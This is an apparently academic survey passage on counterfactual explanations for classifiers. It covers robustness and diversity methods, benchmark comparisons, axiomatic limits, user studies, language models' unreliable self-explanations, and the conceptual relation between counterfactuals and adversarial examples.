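Similar people can get very different counterfactuals even when nobody has manipulated the classifier. Suppose a classifier rejects values between −5 and 5 on a single feature. The nearest counterfactual is 5 for someone at 0.1 and −5 for someone at −0.1, so two almost identical people receive opposite advice. In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2023) respond to Slack and colleagues' call for more stable explanations and argue that a method cannot avoid this problem if it returns only the nearest counterfactual.

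They solve this by returning more than one counterfactual. If a method lists every counterfactual whose distance from the input is within ε of the smallest, the original nearest one stays on the list as long as the input moves by less than ε/2. With an ε of 0.5, both people in the example would see both 5 and −5. The full list can be infinite, so in practice they start from nearby training records in the target class and drop any that lie in nearly the same direction as a closer one. They then move each remaining record towards the original input until it almost reaches the boundary.

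Leofante and Potyka compared this method with DiCE by adding slight noise to an input and generating a second set of up to five counterfactuals. They measured how far each counterfactual was from its closest match in the other set. The average distance on a diabetes dataset was 0.21 for their method and 0.33 for DiCE, and on data about online news articles it was 0.88 and 1.73. Their method doesn't follow gradients, so the manipulation that Slack and colleagues describe should be harder against it, but Leofante and Potyka did not test it on manipulated classifiers. Diversity alone evidently doesn't prevent manipulation, since DiCE returned four counterfactuals for each community and was still vulnerable.

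A diverse set gives no protection against retraining if all its members lie on the boundary. In the two-feature example, lowering the weight of a to 1.9 invalidates both (2, 1) and (1, 3). The last step of Leofante and Potyka's method creates the same weakness by moving every counterfactual close to the boundary. When they left it out, the average distance from the input on the diabetes data rose from 1.13 to 1.38, and the sets were almost as stable as before, at 0.22. Leaving it out also gives each counterfactual a safety margin, though Leofante and Potyka did not test how well the counterfactuals survive retraining.

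## How the generation methods compare in tests

The people who design a method usually test it themselves, and they choose the data and the methods they compare it with. A benchmark runs many methods on the same inputs. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods, and Recourse Bench (Ahmed and colleagues, June 2026) covers 27.

Ahmed and colleagues ran their main tests on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Boston Housing and Credit, a set of borrowers' records. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each. For every combination of method, dataset and classifier, they drew at most 50 test inputs that had received an unfavourable prediction. They mostly kept the settings from the original papers, because tuning 27 methods would have taken too much computing.

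### What the scores measure

Besides validity and sparsity, the benchmark reports proximity, which is the straight-line distance between an input and its counterfactual after rescaling. It measures plausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest training records, so a lower score is better. Running time is the total for all inputs, so 250 seconds for 50 people is an average of five seconds each.

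The averages appear to cover only valid counterfactuals, which makes methods that often fail look better than they are. On COMPAS with the linear model, Gravitational, a method that pulls counterfactuals towards the centre of the target class, had the shortest average distance (0.119) but succeeded for only 5 of the 50 defendants.

A valid counterfactual can be an impossible record. For the linear model on Adult, all of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid. They changed all 51 columns of the encoded data, yet their average distance from the original was only 0.239. Many of those columns record a category as 0 or 1, and fully switching just one would add at least 1 to the distance. A typical ROAR counterfactual must therefore contain fractional values in these columns. It also seems to change the person's sex, which the benchmark was meant to hold fixed.

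### From a linear model to a neural network

The table shows results on COMPAS for methods from earlier sections. LARR is the method from *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*.

| Method | Valid, linear | Valid, network | Distance, linear | Distance, network | Seconds, linear | Seconds, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 74% | 0.162 | 0.070 | 0.9 | 40.2 |
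| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 0.348 | 0.438 | 264.7 | 255.2 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 100% | 0.490 | 0.386 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 100% | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| REVISE | 100% | 70% | 0.558 | 0.330 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| FACE | 96% | 84% | 0.220 | 0.073 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ROAR | 100% | 88% | 0.663 | 0.371 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| PROBE | 100% | 68% | 0.375 | 0.089 | 16.0 | 675.2 |
| LARR | 100% | 0% | 0.756 | none | 0.5 | 0.6 |

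Ahmed and colleagues suggest that many methods either assume the classifier is roughly linear near the input or struggle with a neural network's gradients. Growing Spheres and C-CHVAE avoid both problems by sampling until the prediction changes, and their success rates stayed at 100 per cent.

LARR depends heavily on the linear assumption. Like ROAR, it works on a linear approximation fitted with LIME, so a counterfactual can cross the approximate boundary without crossing the network's. It also uses a forecast of the lender's next model. A setting called β controls how much it relies on that forecast, from complete reliance at 0 to planning for the worst case at 1. Even for a linear model, the result is guaranteed to be optimal only when β is 0 or 1, and Ahmed and colleagues set it to 0.5. LARR doesn't fail on every neural network, though. Its validity was 72 per cent on Adult, 78 per cent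 on Credit and 100 per cent on Boston Housing.

With 50 inputs, sampling error alone means the 74 per cent for Wachter and colleagues' method could be anything from about 60 to 84 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS tests with four random draws of inputs and report only minor variation. The results of the four draws are similar, but their averages can be far from the main results. On the neural network, the validity of Wachter and colleagues' method averaged 87.5 per cent. DiCE's average distance was 1.33, three times the figure in the table. CFVAE, which trains a generator to produce counterfactuals, averaged 77 per cent validity, against 38 per cent in the main test. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, so some setting probably differed between the two sets of runs. LARR's failure is more certain, since it scored zero in all four draws.

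The repeated tests also support the suspicion about averages. When Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded for more people, its average distance rose from 0.070 to 0.119, probably because the average now included harder cases.

### The price of realism

On Credit with the linear model, FACE's counterfactuals were about three times as far from the original inputs as those from Wachter and colleagues' method (0.387 against 0.128), but closer to the training data (0.112 against 0.170). FACE returns real training records, so it has an unfair advantage on the second measure if the benchmark counts a record as its own nearest neighbour. CFVAE's counterfactuals were closer still to the training data, at an average distance of 0.026, but they were 2.137 away from the original inputs and changed about 13 of the 20 columns.

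*NICE* (2021) found a similar trade-off in an earlier comparison. The version of its method that returns an unmodified real case was fast and gave plausible counterfactuals, but they were farther from the original input than DiCE's.

Ahmed and colleagues also state that changing few features often makes a counterfactual less plausible, citing Wachter and colleagues' method as an example. Their COMPAS results show the opposite. On the linear model, Wachter and colleagues' method changed one feature and scored 0.027 for distance to the training data, while PROBE and ROAR changed all seven columns and scored 0.344 and 0.430. The claim fits their Credit results better, where CVAS changed one feature and scored 0.361, much worse than FACE, which changed about six.

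### How long the methods take

Wachter and colleagues' method ran in under a second on all four linear models and on the neural network for Boston Housing. On the other three neural networks, it took 8 seconds for Adult, 38 for Credit and 40 for COMPAS, although Ahmed and colleagues say it consistently runs in under a second.

These are totals for the whole sample, so even the slowest run took less than a second per person. DiCE's hundreds of seconds are also a total. It took only about five seconds per defendant on COMPAS, so it seems less of a problem than Ahmed and colleagues warn for a website that answers loan applicants immediately. *CounterNet* (2021) reports a similar 4.6 seconds per input for DiverseCF, which appears to be DiCE under another name and was the slowest method in that comparison. The paper's own method, which trains the classifier and a counterfactual generator together,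 ran about a thousand times faster than the others.

Feature Tweak found valid counterfactuals for every input to a random forest of 100 trees, but on the Credit dataset it took more than 11 hours, or at least 13 minutes per borrower. All of these times were measured on an ordinary laptop.

### Five counterfactuals per applicant

Ahmed and colleagues tested diversity on the German credit dataset by asking for up to five counterfactuals per applicant. DiCE took 341 seconds for the linear model and 438 for the neural network, and its counterfactuals were all valid and distinct. Leofante and Potyka's method, which starts from real records, took 1.2 seconds for the neural network. Its counterfactuals were also all valid and distinct, but they were closer together, with an average distance of 0.263 between members of a set, compared with 1.073 for DiCE.

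Much of that difference arises because DiCE's counterfactuals are farther from the applicant's original input. Their average distance from it was 1.104, compared with 0.227 for Leofante and Potyka's. Counterfactuals that are all close to the input can't be far from each other. Dividing the spread of each set by its distance from the input gives 1.16 for Leofante and Potyka and 0.97 for DiCE, so Leofante and Potyka's faster method offers slightly more variety for the amount of change it requires. Neither figure shows whether the counterfactuals involve different actions.

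### After a correction to the data

To test robustness, Ahmed and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a classifier trained on German credit, then checked them against one trained on South German Credit. The second dataset contains the same loans from 1973 to 1975, with severe coding errors corrected, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), although Ahmed and colleagues call it the future distribution. Upadhyay and colleagues had already used the two versions and called the difference a "data correction shift". The test therefore shows how counterfactuals hold up when a lender corrects its records, but gives little evidence about how they would hold up for later borrowers.

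The table shows the results for the neural network. RBR (robust Bayesian recourse) is designed to handle shifts in the data. TReX and APAS, like CVAS, are meant to withstand changes to the model.

| Method | Valid at first | Valid under both classifiers | Share of the valid ones that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% | 70% |
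| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% | 46% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% | 57% |

The last column is the second percentage divided by the first. Ahmed and colleagues describe their score as the share of originally valid counterfactuals that stay valid, but their formula divides by all the inputs. The results fit the formula. If there were 50 applicants, PROBE's score of 34 per cent is 17 of them, but it started with 30 valid counterfactuals, and 34 per cent of 30 is not a whole number.

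PROBE's low score therefore partly reflects its poor start. The test was also the wrong one for PROBE, which protects applicants who narrowly miss their target and makes no allowance for a new classifier. The benchmark ran it with a permitted invalidation rate of 35 per cent, so it was set to provide only limited protection even against small misses.

LARR's perfect score is harder to interpret because LARR found no valid counterfactuals for the neural network on COMPAS. Ahmed and colleagues also report no distances for their robustness test, so LARR may have scored well by requiring very large changes. For the neural network on Adult, its average distance was 1.957, about eight times RBR's 0.248. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* reports that the local approximation was at its worst on German credit. LARR still achieved high validity there, but it required larger changes,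 and RBR offered a better trade-off between validity and the size of the changes.

### Which published results held up

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to reproduce the main claims of the original papers. Where a paper had published a number, they counted the result as reproduced if theirs was within 15 per cent of it. Their notes add up to 725 comparisons for 15 methods, and 517 of these comparisons (71 per cent) passed. They verified all the empirical claims they examined for three methods, APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace.

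Other methods did less well. Half of ROAR's 72 results passed. Its validity was generally close to the published figures, but its costs often differed. For Leofante and Potyka's method, 57 of 132 results passed, and distances and running times varied with the optimisation settings. A mismatch doesn't prove the original paper was wrong, because random numbers, hardware and software versions can change the outcome.

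The remaining 12 methods include some of the best known: DiCE, FACE, REVISE, C-CHVAE and Wachter and colleagues' method. For these, Ahmed and colleagues mostly checked only whether the methods behave as described, often on small artificial examples. For Wachter and colleagues' method, scaling by the median absolute deviation reduced the change in a heavily penalized feature from 0.238 to 0.003, and the counterfactual still crossed the threshold. This confirms that the scaling works as intended, but Ahmed and colleagues did not reproduce the law-school or diabetes results.

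### What the tests leave out

The benchmark covers only tabular data, with at most 51 columns, and does not yet handle methods based on causal models. Its COMPAS classifiers are right only 66 to 69 per cent of the time, so a counterfactual that changes a classifier's prediction is weak evidence about the defendant. Rankings of methods on such data may not hold for network traffic, where the features constrain each other differently.

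These tests also did not have people judge the counterfactuals. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared seven automatic measures with 167 online participants' ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all three datasets, the number of changed features, the distance from the original input and the distance to the training data had almost no correlation with overall ratings. Only a measure of how clearly a counterfactual belonged to its predicted class correlated significantly with them (0.31).

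The correlations were stronger on the mushroom data, from −0.38 to −0.64, which the paper interprets as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. However, its printed rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless the researchers reversed the scores before the analysis, the correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes. The correlations were mostly positive on the obesity data and showed no clear pattern on the heart disease data.

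Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations, and every type of model they report predicted the ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, all from one generation method, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. A modest link between the automatic scores and what people value could still exist, but it would be a poor basis for choosing one method over another.

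## What a counterfactual tells a user about the decision boundary

A valid counterfactual shows a user that the classifier rejects the original input and accepts one altered version of it. If the classifier's score changes smoothly, the user can also infer that the straight line between the two inputs crosses the decision boundary at least once, though it may cross three times or more. To infer anything further, the user needs to know something about the classifier or how the counterfactual was found.

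A user can learn more from a counterfactual if she knows how the search works. If a classifier rejects (1, 1) and an exact solver returns (2, 1) as the nearest counterfactual by Manhattan distance, the classifier must also reject every input less than 1 away from (1, 1). A gradient search doesn't guarantee this, because it may have missed a closer counterfactual.

A counterfactual also doesn't show that the change would alter the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. Suppose past borrowers with a high b repaid their loans more often, but only because b tends to be high among people with secure jobs. An applicant who raises b gets her loan but is as likely to default as before.

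### Three classifiers with the same two counterfactuals

The classifier in the two-feature example accepts an input when 2a + b is at least 5, and both (2, 1) and (1, 3) lie on its boundary. Suppose a user knows these two points and that the classifier is linear, but not its weights. The boundary must have the form pa + qb = r. The two points give 2p + q = r and p + 3q = r, so p = 2q and r = 5q, and dividing by q leaves 2a + b = 5. She now knows the whole boundary and can predict the decision for any input, however far from her own. She still doesn't know the scores, because doubling every weight would double the scores without moving the boundary. With d features, she would generally need d points to find the boundary.

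The points also have to lie exactly on the boundary. DiCE's hinge loss favours points with a score of 1, such as (2.5, 1) and (1, 4), and the same calculation then gives the line 2a + b = 6. A user who relied on that line would expect the classifier to reject (2.2, 1), which it accepts.

If the classifier isn't linear, the inference fails altogether. A second classifier might accept an input when a(b + 1) is at least 4. It rejects (1, 1), where the product is 2. Its nearest counterfactual by Manhattan distance is again (2, 1), and with a held at 1 the nearest is again (1, 3). But its boundary is a curve through (0.5, 7), (1, 3), (1.5, 1.67), (2, 1) and (4, 0). The curve lies below the straight line through the two counterfactuals, closer to the original input, in the stretch between them, and above the line everywhere else.

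The decision tree described earlier, which accepts if a is at least 2 or b is at least 3, has the same two counterfactuals. Its boundary has a corner at (2, 3).

| Input | Line: 2a + b ≥ 5 | Curve: a(b + 1) ≥ 4 | Tree: a ≥ 2 or b ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | reject | reject | reject |
| (2, 1) | accept | accept | accept |
| (1, 3) | accept | accept | accept |
| (1.5, 1.8) | reject | accept | reject |
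| (1.5, 2) | accept | accept | reject |
| (0.5, 4.5) | accept | reject | accept |
| (3, 0) | accept | reject | accept |

An applicant at (1, 1) would receive the same two suggestions whichever classifier the lender used. If she made half of each change, she would reach (1.5, 2), where the line and the curve accept her but the tree rejects her. If she raised a by twice the recommended amount and b fell by one, she would be at (3, 0), where the curve rejects her.

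The classifier's output for one more input, (1.5, 2), would distinguish the tree from the other two. But most people who receive a counterfactual can't submit test inputs, and someone who can submit enough of them could also copy the model.

### One case or a general rule

An applicant reads the same explanation, "Raise a to 2," whether the classifier is the tree, the line or the curve. Under the tree, this works for everyone. Under the line and the curve, it works only for people whose b is at least 1.

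*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* formally defines this difference for classifiers whose features each have finitely many values. It sets out nine axioms, or properties that an explanation method might have. In its example, a program decides where to take a friend based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. It would pick the mountains if the friend liked skiing instead, so "skiing" is a valid counterfactual. The paper calls this explanation credulous because it guarantees a different decision only if everything else stays the same. On a mild day, the program picks the cinema even for a skier. "Hot" is a sceptical explanation for the same friend, because the program never picks the cinema on a hot day, whatever the friend likes.

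A user would obviously prefer the sceptical kind, but the paper proves that no method can always provide it. More exactly, no method can satisfy all three of these axioms:

- Success: the method returns at least one explanation for every input.
- Novelty: the explanation contains only values that the original input lacks.
- Strong validity: every input with those values gets a different class from the original.

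A credulous explanation can exist even when no combination of new values guarantees acceptance. Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features and accepts an input only when exactly one is on, and the original input has both on. Switching off the first feature changes the decision, so a credulous explanation exists. But the first feature is also off in the input with both features off, which the classifier rejects. The same problem applies to switching off the second feature, and switching off both produces that rejected input.

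The paper lists seven such incompatible sets of axioms. Another of these sets shows that no method can always find an informative explanation, mention only values the input doesn't already have, and give the same explanation to everyone who gets the same decision. In the example, the classifier rejects inputs with both features on and inputs with both off, so any value a shared explanation could mention is already present in some rejected input. A lender that wants to send the same letter to every refused applicant may have the same problem.

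A method can also name the part of the input that has to change without saying what it should change to. For example, the program picks the beach on a hot day and would choose something else at any other temperature, so "It was hot" covers every alternative in three words. The paper argues that people would like such explanations better because they are short, but it doesn't test this on anyone. Such explanations don't always exist. On a freezing day, the program picks the cinema for someone who likes reading. Neither the temperature nor the hobby works as an explanation, because a mild day or a taste for climbing would still lead to the cinema.

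Nearly all existing methods, including those of Wachter and colleagues, Dandl and colleagues, and Mothilal and colleagues, give credulous explanations, partly because these are easier to check. A user can check one by making the change and running the classifier once, but to check a sceptical explanation, she has to show that no input with the stated values has the original class. With 30 yes-or-no features, an explanation that fixes one of them leaves 2²⁹, or about 537 million, inputs to consider. The paper proves that this check is co-NP-complete for classifiers written as logical formulas, so no known method is fast in every case. The usual counterfactual is easy to verify and always exists if the method may change any feature, but it describes only one person's case.

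### What the recipient has to assume

Someone who acts on a counterfactual has to make assumptions about much that it leaves out. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* groups these into four. People assume that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action, and that the spread of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. They also assume that an explanation can ignore the rest of a person's life, and that the model is stable, monotonic and has only two outcomes.

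The paper illustrates the gap between features and actions with income and length of employment. In the linear example, let a stand for income and b for length of employment. An applicant at (1, 1) learns that she needs to raise a to 2, so she finds a better-paid job. Her income is now 2, but her length of employment has fallen to 0, so her score is 4 + 0 − 5 = −1. If she had stayed in her old job until her next pay rise, she might have reached (1.6, 2), which scores 0.2, and the lender would have accepted her with a smaller rise in income than the counterfactual specified.

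A counterfactual holds every feature fixed except the ones it changes, but it usually doesn't list the fixed features. If length of employment is one of them, the recipient may not know that it counts, and may change it while following the explanation. Telling her what she must not change would help, but with dozens of features, that list could be much longer than the explanation.

Scaling by the training data affects which feature an explanation names, so two lenders can explain the same refusal differently. In the paper's example, a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's data and $10,000 when scaled by a competitor's. If an applicant could qualify with either $7,500 more income or one more year in the job, the first lender would tell her to wait and the second would tell her to earn more.

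A loan applicant may care more about other parts of her life than about the loan. If she plans to change jobs for better health insurance, she is unlikely to stay in her current job because a lender would like to see a longer record of employment. A higher income, on the other hand, would improve many things besides her access to credit, so it may be a better choice than a change that the lender's distance measure treats as smaller.

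A model is monotonic in a feature if moving that feature in the recommended direction never makes the result worse. Without this property, a counterfactual can mislead someone who makes a larger change than it specifies. The paper imagines a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. An applicant told to reach two years might wait for five to be safe, and the lender would refuse them again. The earlier calculations of safety margins assumed a linear classifier, for which going further always helps.

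Loans also come with different interest rates. A borrower who would only accept a low rate may learn from a counterfactual how to qualify for a high-interest loan and conclude that nothing better is on offer. The low rate may have a separate boundary, which she can't locate from a point on the high-rate boundary.

### The changed feature may not be the main reason

US credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official guidance suggests ways of finding them that don't involve the decision boundary. One is to look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

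In the linear example, suppose the average applicant has a = 1.5 and b = 4, which contribute 3 and 4 points to the score. The applicant at (1, 1) gets 2 points from a and 1 from b. She is one point below average on a and three below on b, so b is the principal reason for the refusal. Her nearest counterfactual by Manhattan distance changes only a, because each unit of a adds more to the score than a unit of b. Both explanations are correct, since the principal reason is the feature that counted most against her and the counterfactual is a small change that would have been enough to reverse the decision.

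*The Hidden Assumptions* points out that a method that looks for easy changes may pass over characteristics such as race, even when the decision depends heavily on them. The recipient could then believe that the outcome was under her control. Someone who suspects discrimination therefore needs to know which features the search could change. A lender that holds race constant to keep its advice practical removes evidence that an auditor would want.

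### A nearest-neighbour rule as a stand-in for a reader

Mothilal and colleagues tested how well a set of counterfactuals conveys the local boundary, using a simple nearest-neighbour rule in place of human readers. They gave the rule only the original input and its counterfactuals. For any new input, it predicts the class of the closest of these points.

To test the rule, they drew 1,000 random points around each original input at each of three distances, the smallest being half the median absolute deviation of each numerical feature. They compared the rule's predictions with the classifier's, and did the same for the linear approximation that LIME fits using 5,000 samples. Since most nearby points receive the original class, they scored the predictions with F1 for the target class. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision, the share of predicted members that actually belong to the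 class, with recall, the share of actual members that are correctly predicted.

On the Adult data, with four counterfactuals per input and the smallest distance, the rule scored 0.44 and LIME 0.19. The rule also did better in most other settings. On LendingClub, with ten counterfactuals and the smallest distance, the rule's F1 fell below LIME's because it missed many points that the classifier accepts. Its precision was still higher, at 0.61 against LIME's 0.19, because LIME put most of the points in the target class.

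These results show that a few counterfactuals give usable information about the boundary, but 0.44 is far from reliable prediction. Even the nearest test points stayed close to the original person only in age and working hours. The other six features in this version of Adult, including occupation, education and marital status, are categorical and took random values at every distance. This put LIME at a disadvantage, because its approximation is meant for the neighbourhood of the input.

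Diversity didn't seem to matter much either. Except on LendingClub, counterfactuals from random restarts or from DiCE without its diversity term generally gave similar F1 scores. Two counterfactuals gave most of the improvement.

Mothilal and colleagues describe the rule as a best case of how a reader might rationally extrapolate, but in one respect it does worse than almost any reader. Given the original input (1, 1) and the counterfactuals (2, 1) and (1, 3), it predicts acceptance for any point with a above 1.5 or b above 2, because such a point is closer to a counterfactual than to the original. It therefore predicts acceptance for (1.6, 1), which the classifier rejects with a score of −0.8. A person told that she needs an a of 2 would hardly conclude that 1.6 was enough. The halfway point lies on the boundary only if the counterfactual is as far beyond the boundary as the original is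 short of it, so the rule favours methods that overshoot.

In other respects the rule is better than a person, who needs effort to compare eight features at once, can forget information, and may have prior beliefs about who deserves a loan. Because the rule's errors and a reader's errors have different causes, a high score for the rule is weak evidence that people would understand the classifier.

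### Whether people predict the classifier better

Few studies test counterfactual explanations with users. *Features of Explainability* cites a review of 117 papers on the subject, of which 21 per cent included any user testing and about 7 per cent tested the specific properties of the method they proposed.

It also reports its own controlled experiment, in which 127 participants tried to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, body weight, duration of drinking, gender and whether the person's stomach was full. In a training phase, participants judged 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because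 he drank 4 units. The control group saw only that he was over the limit. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The accuracy figures cover both phases. Participants given counterfactuals were more accurate than those in the control condition. The difference was statistically reliable but amounted to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40, on a task where guessing would get about half right. They were not reliably more accurate than participants given causal explanations. Participants nevertheless rated counterfactuals as clearly more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, which suggests a difference in understanding that their predictions don't confirm.

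The control group received no explanation, yet its satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly from those of either group that received one. A lender that relied on a satisfaction survey could easily fail to notice that its explanations were uninformative.

Participants improved between the phases on gender and stomach fullness but not on units, weight or duration, whichever explanation they had seen. The number of possible values may be the reason, since duration had 60 in the study and gender had two. A counterfactual about units or weight is supposed to show where a numerical boundary lies, but participants did not measurably improve on the numerical features after eight training cases on each.

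In an earlier study that the paper describes, people used a simulated app for predicting insulin doses. Those who saw contrastive rules, which are closely related to counterfactuals, reported that they understood the system better. But they were no more accurate at predicting it than people who saw no explanation, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. By contrast, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* reports that Wang and Yin found counterfactuals made people better at predicting a system's decisions without reliably making them more confident.

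### Learning to feed aliens

A different kind of experiment measures whether people make better choices. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) had people play an online game in which they fed a pack of aliens. Players chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a decision tree determined whether the pack grew or shrank. Only two plants mattered, and one of them helped only if the amount of the other was right. The game had 12 rounds, and after every second round players saw a counterfactual that would have given a better result, one that would have given a worse result, one of each, or none.

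The analysis covered 158 players. Those who saw better alternatives had significantly larger packs than the control group from the fourth round onwards. Those who saw worse alternatives did no better than the control group, and those who saw both came in between. An approved loan applicant who is told what would have led to a refusal is seeing a worse alternative, so she may learn less than a refused applicant who is told what would have led to approval.

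The players may have grown larger packs without understanding the decision tree, because a better alternative gives them a move they can copy without knowing why it works. When players had to say which plants mattered and which didn't, those who had seen better alternatives got 6.6 out of 10 right and the control group got 6.7. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that the control group's figure is too high, because many of its members answered "I do not know" and were left out of that comparison. The two groups' ratings of how clear and usable the feedback was did not differ significantly.

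*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used an earlier version of the game to compare two ways of generating counterfactuals. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a plausible one taken from the training data. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds, although the researchers had expected the plausible ones to work better. Again the players' ratings didn't reflect this difference, with helpfulness averaging 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. The players with larger packs were also no better at naming the plants that mattered. On average they identified 2.9 of the five correctly, which is not reliably above the 2.5 expected from guessing, while the other group identified 3.2.

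One explanation is that a close counterfactual differs from the player's own choice in fewer or smaller ways, so she can more easily see what changed the outcome. Kuhl and colleagues add that nobody knows what a normal diet for an alien is, so a realistic example had no advantage in this game. The result may not carry over to a loan applicant, who knows what a normal income is. The evidence is also fairly thin, because the researchers excluded 26 of their 100 participants for reasons such as inattention, and the two groups differed only at the end.

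The experiments suggest that counterfactuals help people slightly in predicting a classifier's output and more in choosing a better input. People's own reports don't reliably show how well they do at either, so finding out whether recipients understand a decision requires giving them a task.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

Someone who uses a language model as a classifier can ask it to rewrite an input so that the model's decision would change. This requires no search and produces fluent prose. But unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't test the altered input on the classifier, so the rewrite may not actually change the decision. To check, the user has to submit the rewritten input separately.

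Mayne and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on language models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. When asked for counterfactuals, the models usually gave valid ones that changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually changed too little to alter the decision. In the two-feature example, this would be like suggesting (6, 1) and then (1.5, 1). The first answer shows only that the boundary lies within a wide interval. The second is worse, because a user who believed it would put the boundary in the wrong place.

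## How counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong, such as an image of a turtle that is labelled as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that both can come from minimising the objective introduced earlier, the distance from the original input plus a weighted penalty for missing the target output. A lender explaining a refusal and a fraudster trying to avoid one could minimise this total for the same application and find the same changes.

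Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Adversarial changes are meant to escape notice, so researchers measure distance in ways that favour faint changes to many pixels, while an explanation should change few features. Adversarial images also tend to be unrealistic. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, nevertheless hold that the two are formally equivalent. According to Freiesleben, they reply that an explanation based on a badly chosen distance is still an explanation, and that adversarial examples also work in the physical world, so they can't all be impossible. Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the features mean, since people can understand "£15,000 more income" but not a list of changes to several hundred pixels.

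### Freiesleben's case for two concepts

Freiesleben begins with a thought experiment about a classifier of handwritten digits that is right about every image that has a correct label. Nobody can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples. But a search can still find the nearest image that it puts in another class, such as a 9 that looks much like the original 3, so it does have counterfactuals. Since counterfactuals can exist without adversarial examples, the two can't be the same thing. No real classifier is this good, but the argument only requires that one is conceivable. It doesn't show how often the two coincide in practice.

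He then argues that the other proposed differences can't define the two terms. An engineer may study adversarial examples to understand a model, and an applicant may use a counterfactual to deceive a lender, so people's aims don't distinguish the two. Whether the features are readable doesn't distinguish them either. Researchers have produced adversarial examples for tables of readable features, and *FACE* produced meaningful counterfactuals for images of digits.

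A counterfactual can be an input that the classifier labels correctly or incorrectly, but an adversarial example must be one it labels incorrectly, because a correctly labeled input is no use for an attack.

Freiesleben also finds a smaller difference, which is that distance matters more for counterfactuals than for adversarial examples. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input that the classifier puts in a different class, whereas an adversarial example only has to lie within some distance ε that suits the attacker. Unnecessary changes make an explanation misleading. The classifier in the two-feature example accepts an input if 2a + b is at least 5, so it accepts both (2, 1) and (2, 2). An applicant at (1, 1) who saw only (2, 2) would wrongly conclude that b had to rise. Unnecessary changes don't matter to an attacker, who may even prefer a more distant input because it is more likely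 to fool other models too.

This definition is narrower than ordinary usage because it requires a counterfactual to be the nearest input. DiCE, FACE and ROAR deliberately return more distant inputs, so most of their output would not count as counterfactuals. Freiesleben accepts that a slightly more distant input can still be a useful explanation, and he treats misclassification as the more important difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. If counterfactuals don't have to be nearest, adversarial examples are the nearby counterfactuals that the classifier gets wrong.

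Suppose that an input in the two-feature example should be accepted exactly when a + 2b is at least 5. The classifier correctly rejects (1, 1), where the sum is 3, and correctly accepts (1, 3), where it is 7. But it wrongly accepts the nearest counterfactual, (2, 1), where the sum is 4, so that point is also an adversarial example. If the classifier's own rule were the correct one, (2, 1) would be a correctly classified counterfactual. The search returns (2, 1) in both cases because it never uses the true labels.

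### Four outcomes for a malicious file

The same distinction matters for a malware detector. Suppose it correctly identifies a file as malicious, and someone then alters the file.

| | Verdict changes to harmless | Verdict stays malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour removed | Correct change of verdict | False alarm |
| Harmful behaviour kept | Missed threat | Correct verdict |

When altering a malicious file changes the classifier's verdict, the result is an adversarial example if the harmful behaviour remains, or a counterfactual that the classifier gets right if the behaviour is gone. Both may be equally close to the original and receive the same score.

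The false alarm is also an error, but Freiesleben's definition excludes it because the verdict hasn't changed. The broader definition, an altered input that the classifier gets wrong, would include it. Freiesleben's definition suits evasion, where an attacker wants a different verdict, but the false alarm is the error that matters to someone who has cleaned an infected file and still can't open it.

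The table applies only if the classifier's first verdict was right. If the classifier had flagged a harmless file, a change that altered the verdict but left the file harmless would correct a mistake. Freiesleben's definition covers this case because it depends on whether the classifier is wrong about the altered input, not on whether the verdict and the true label changed together.

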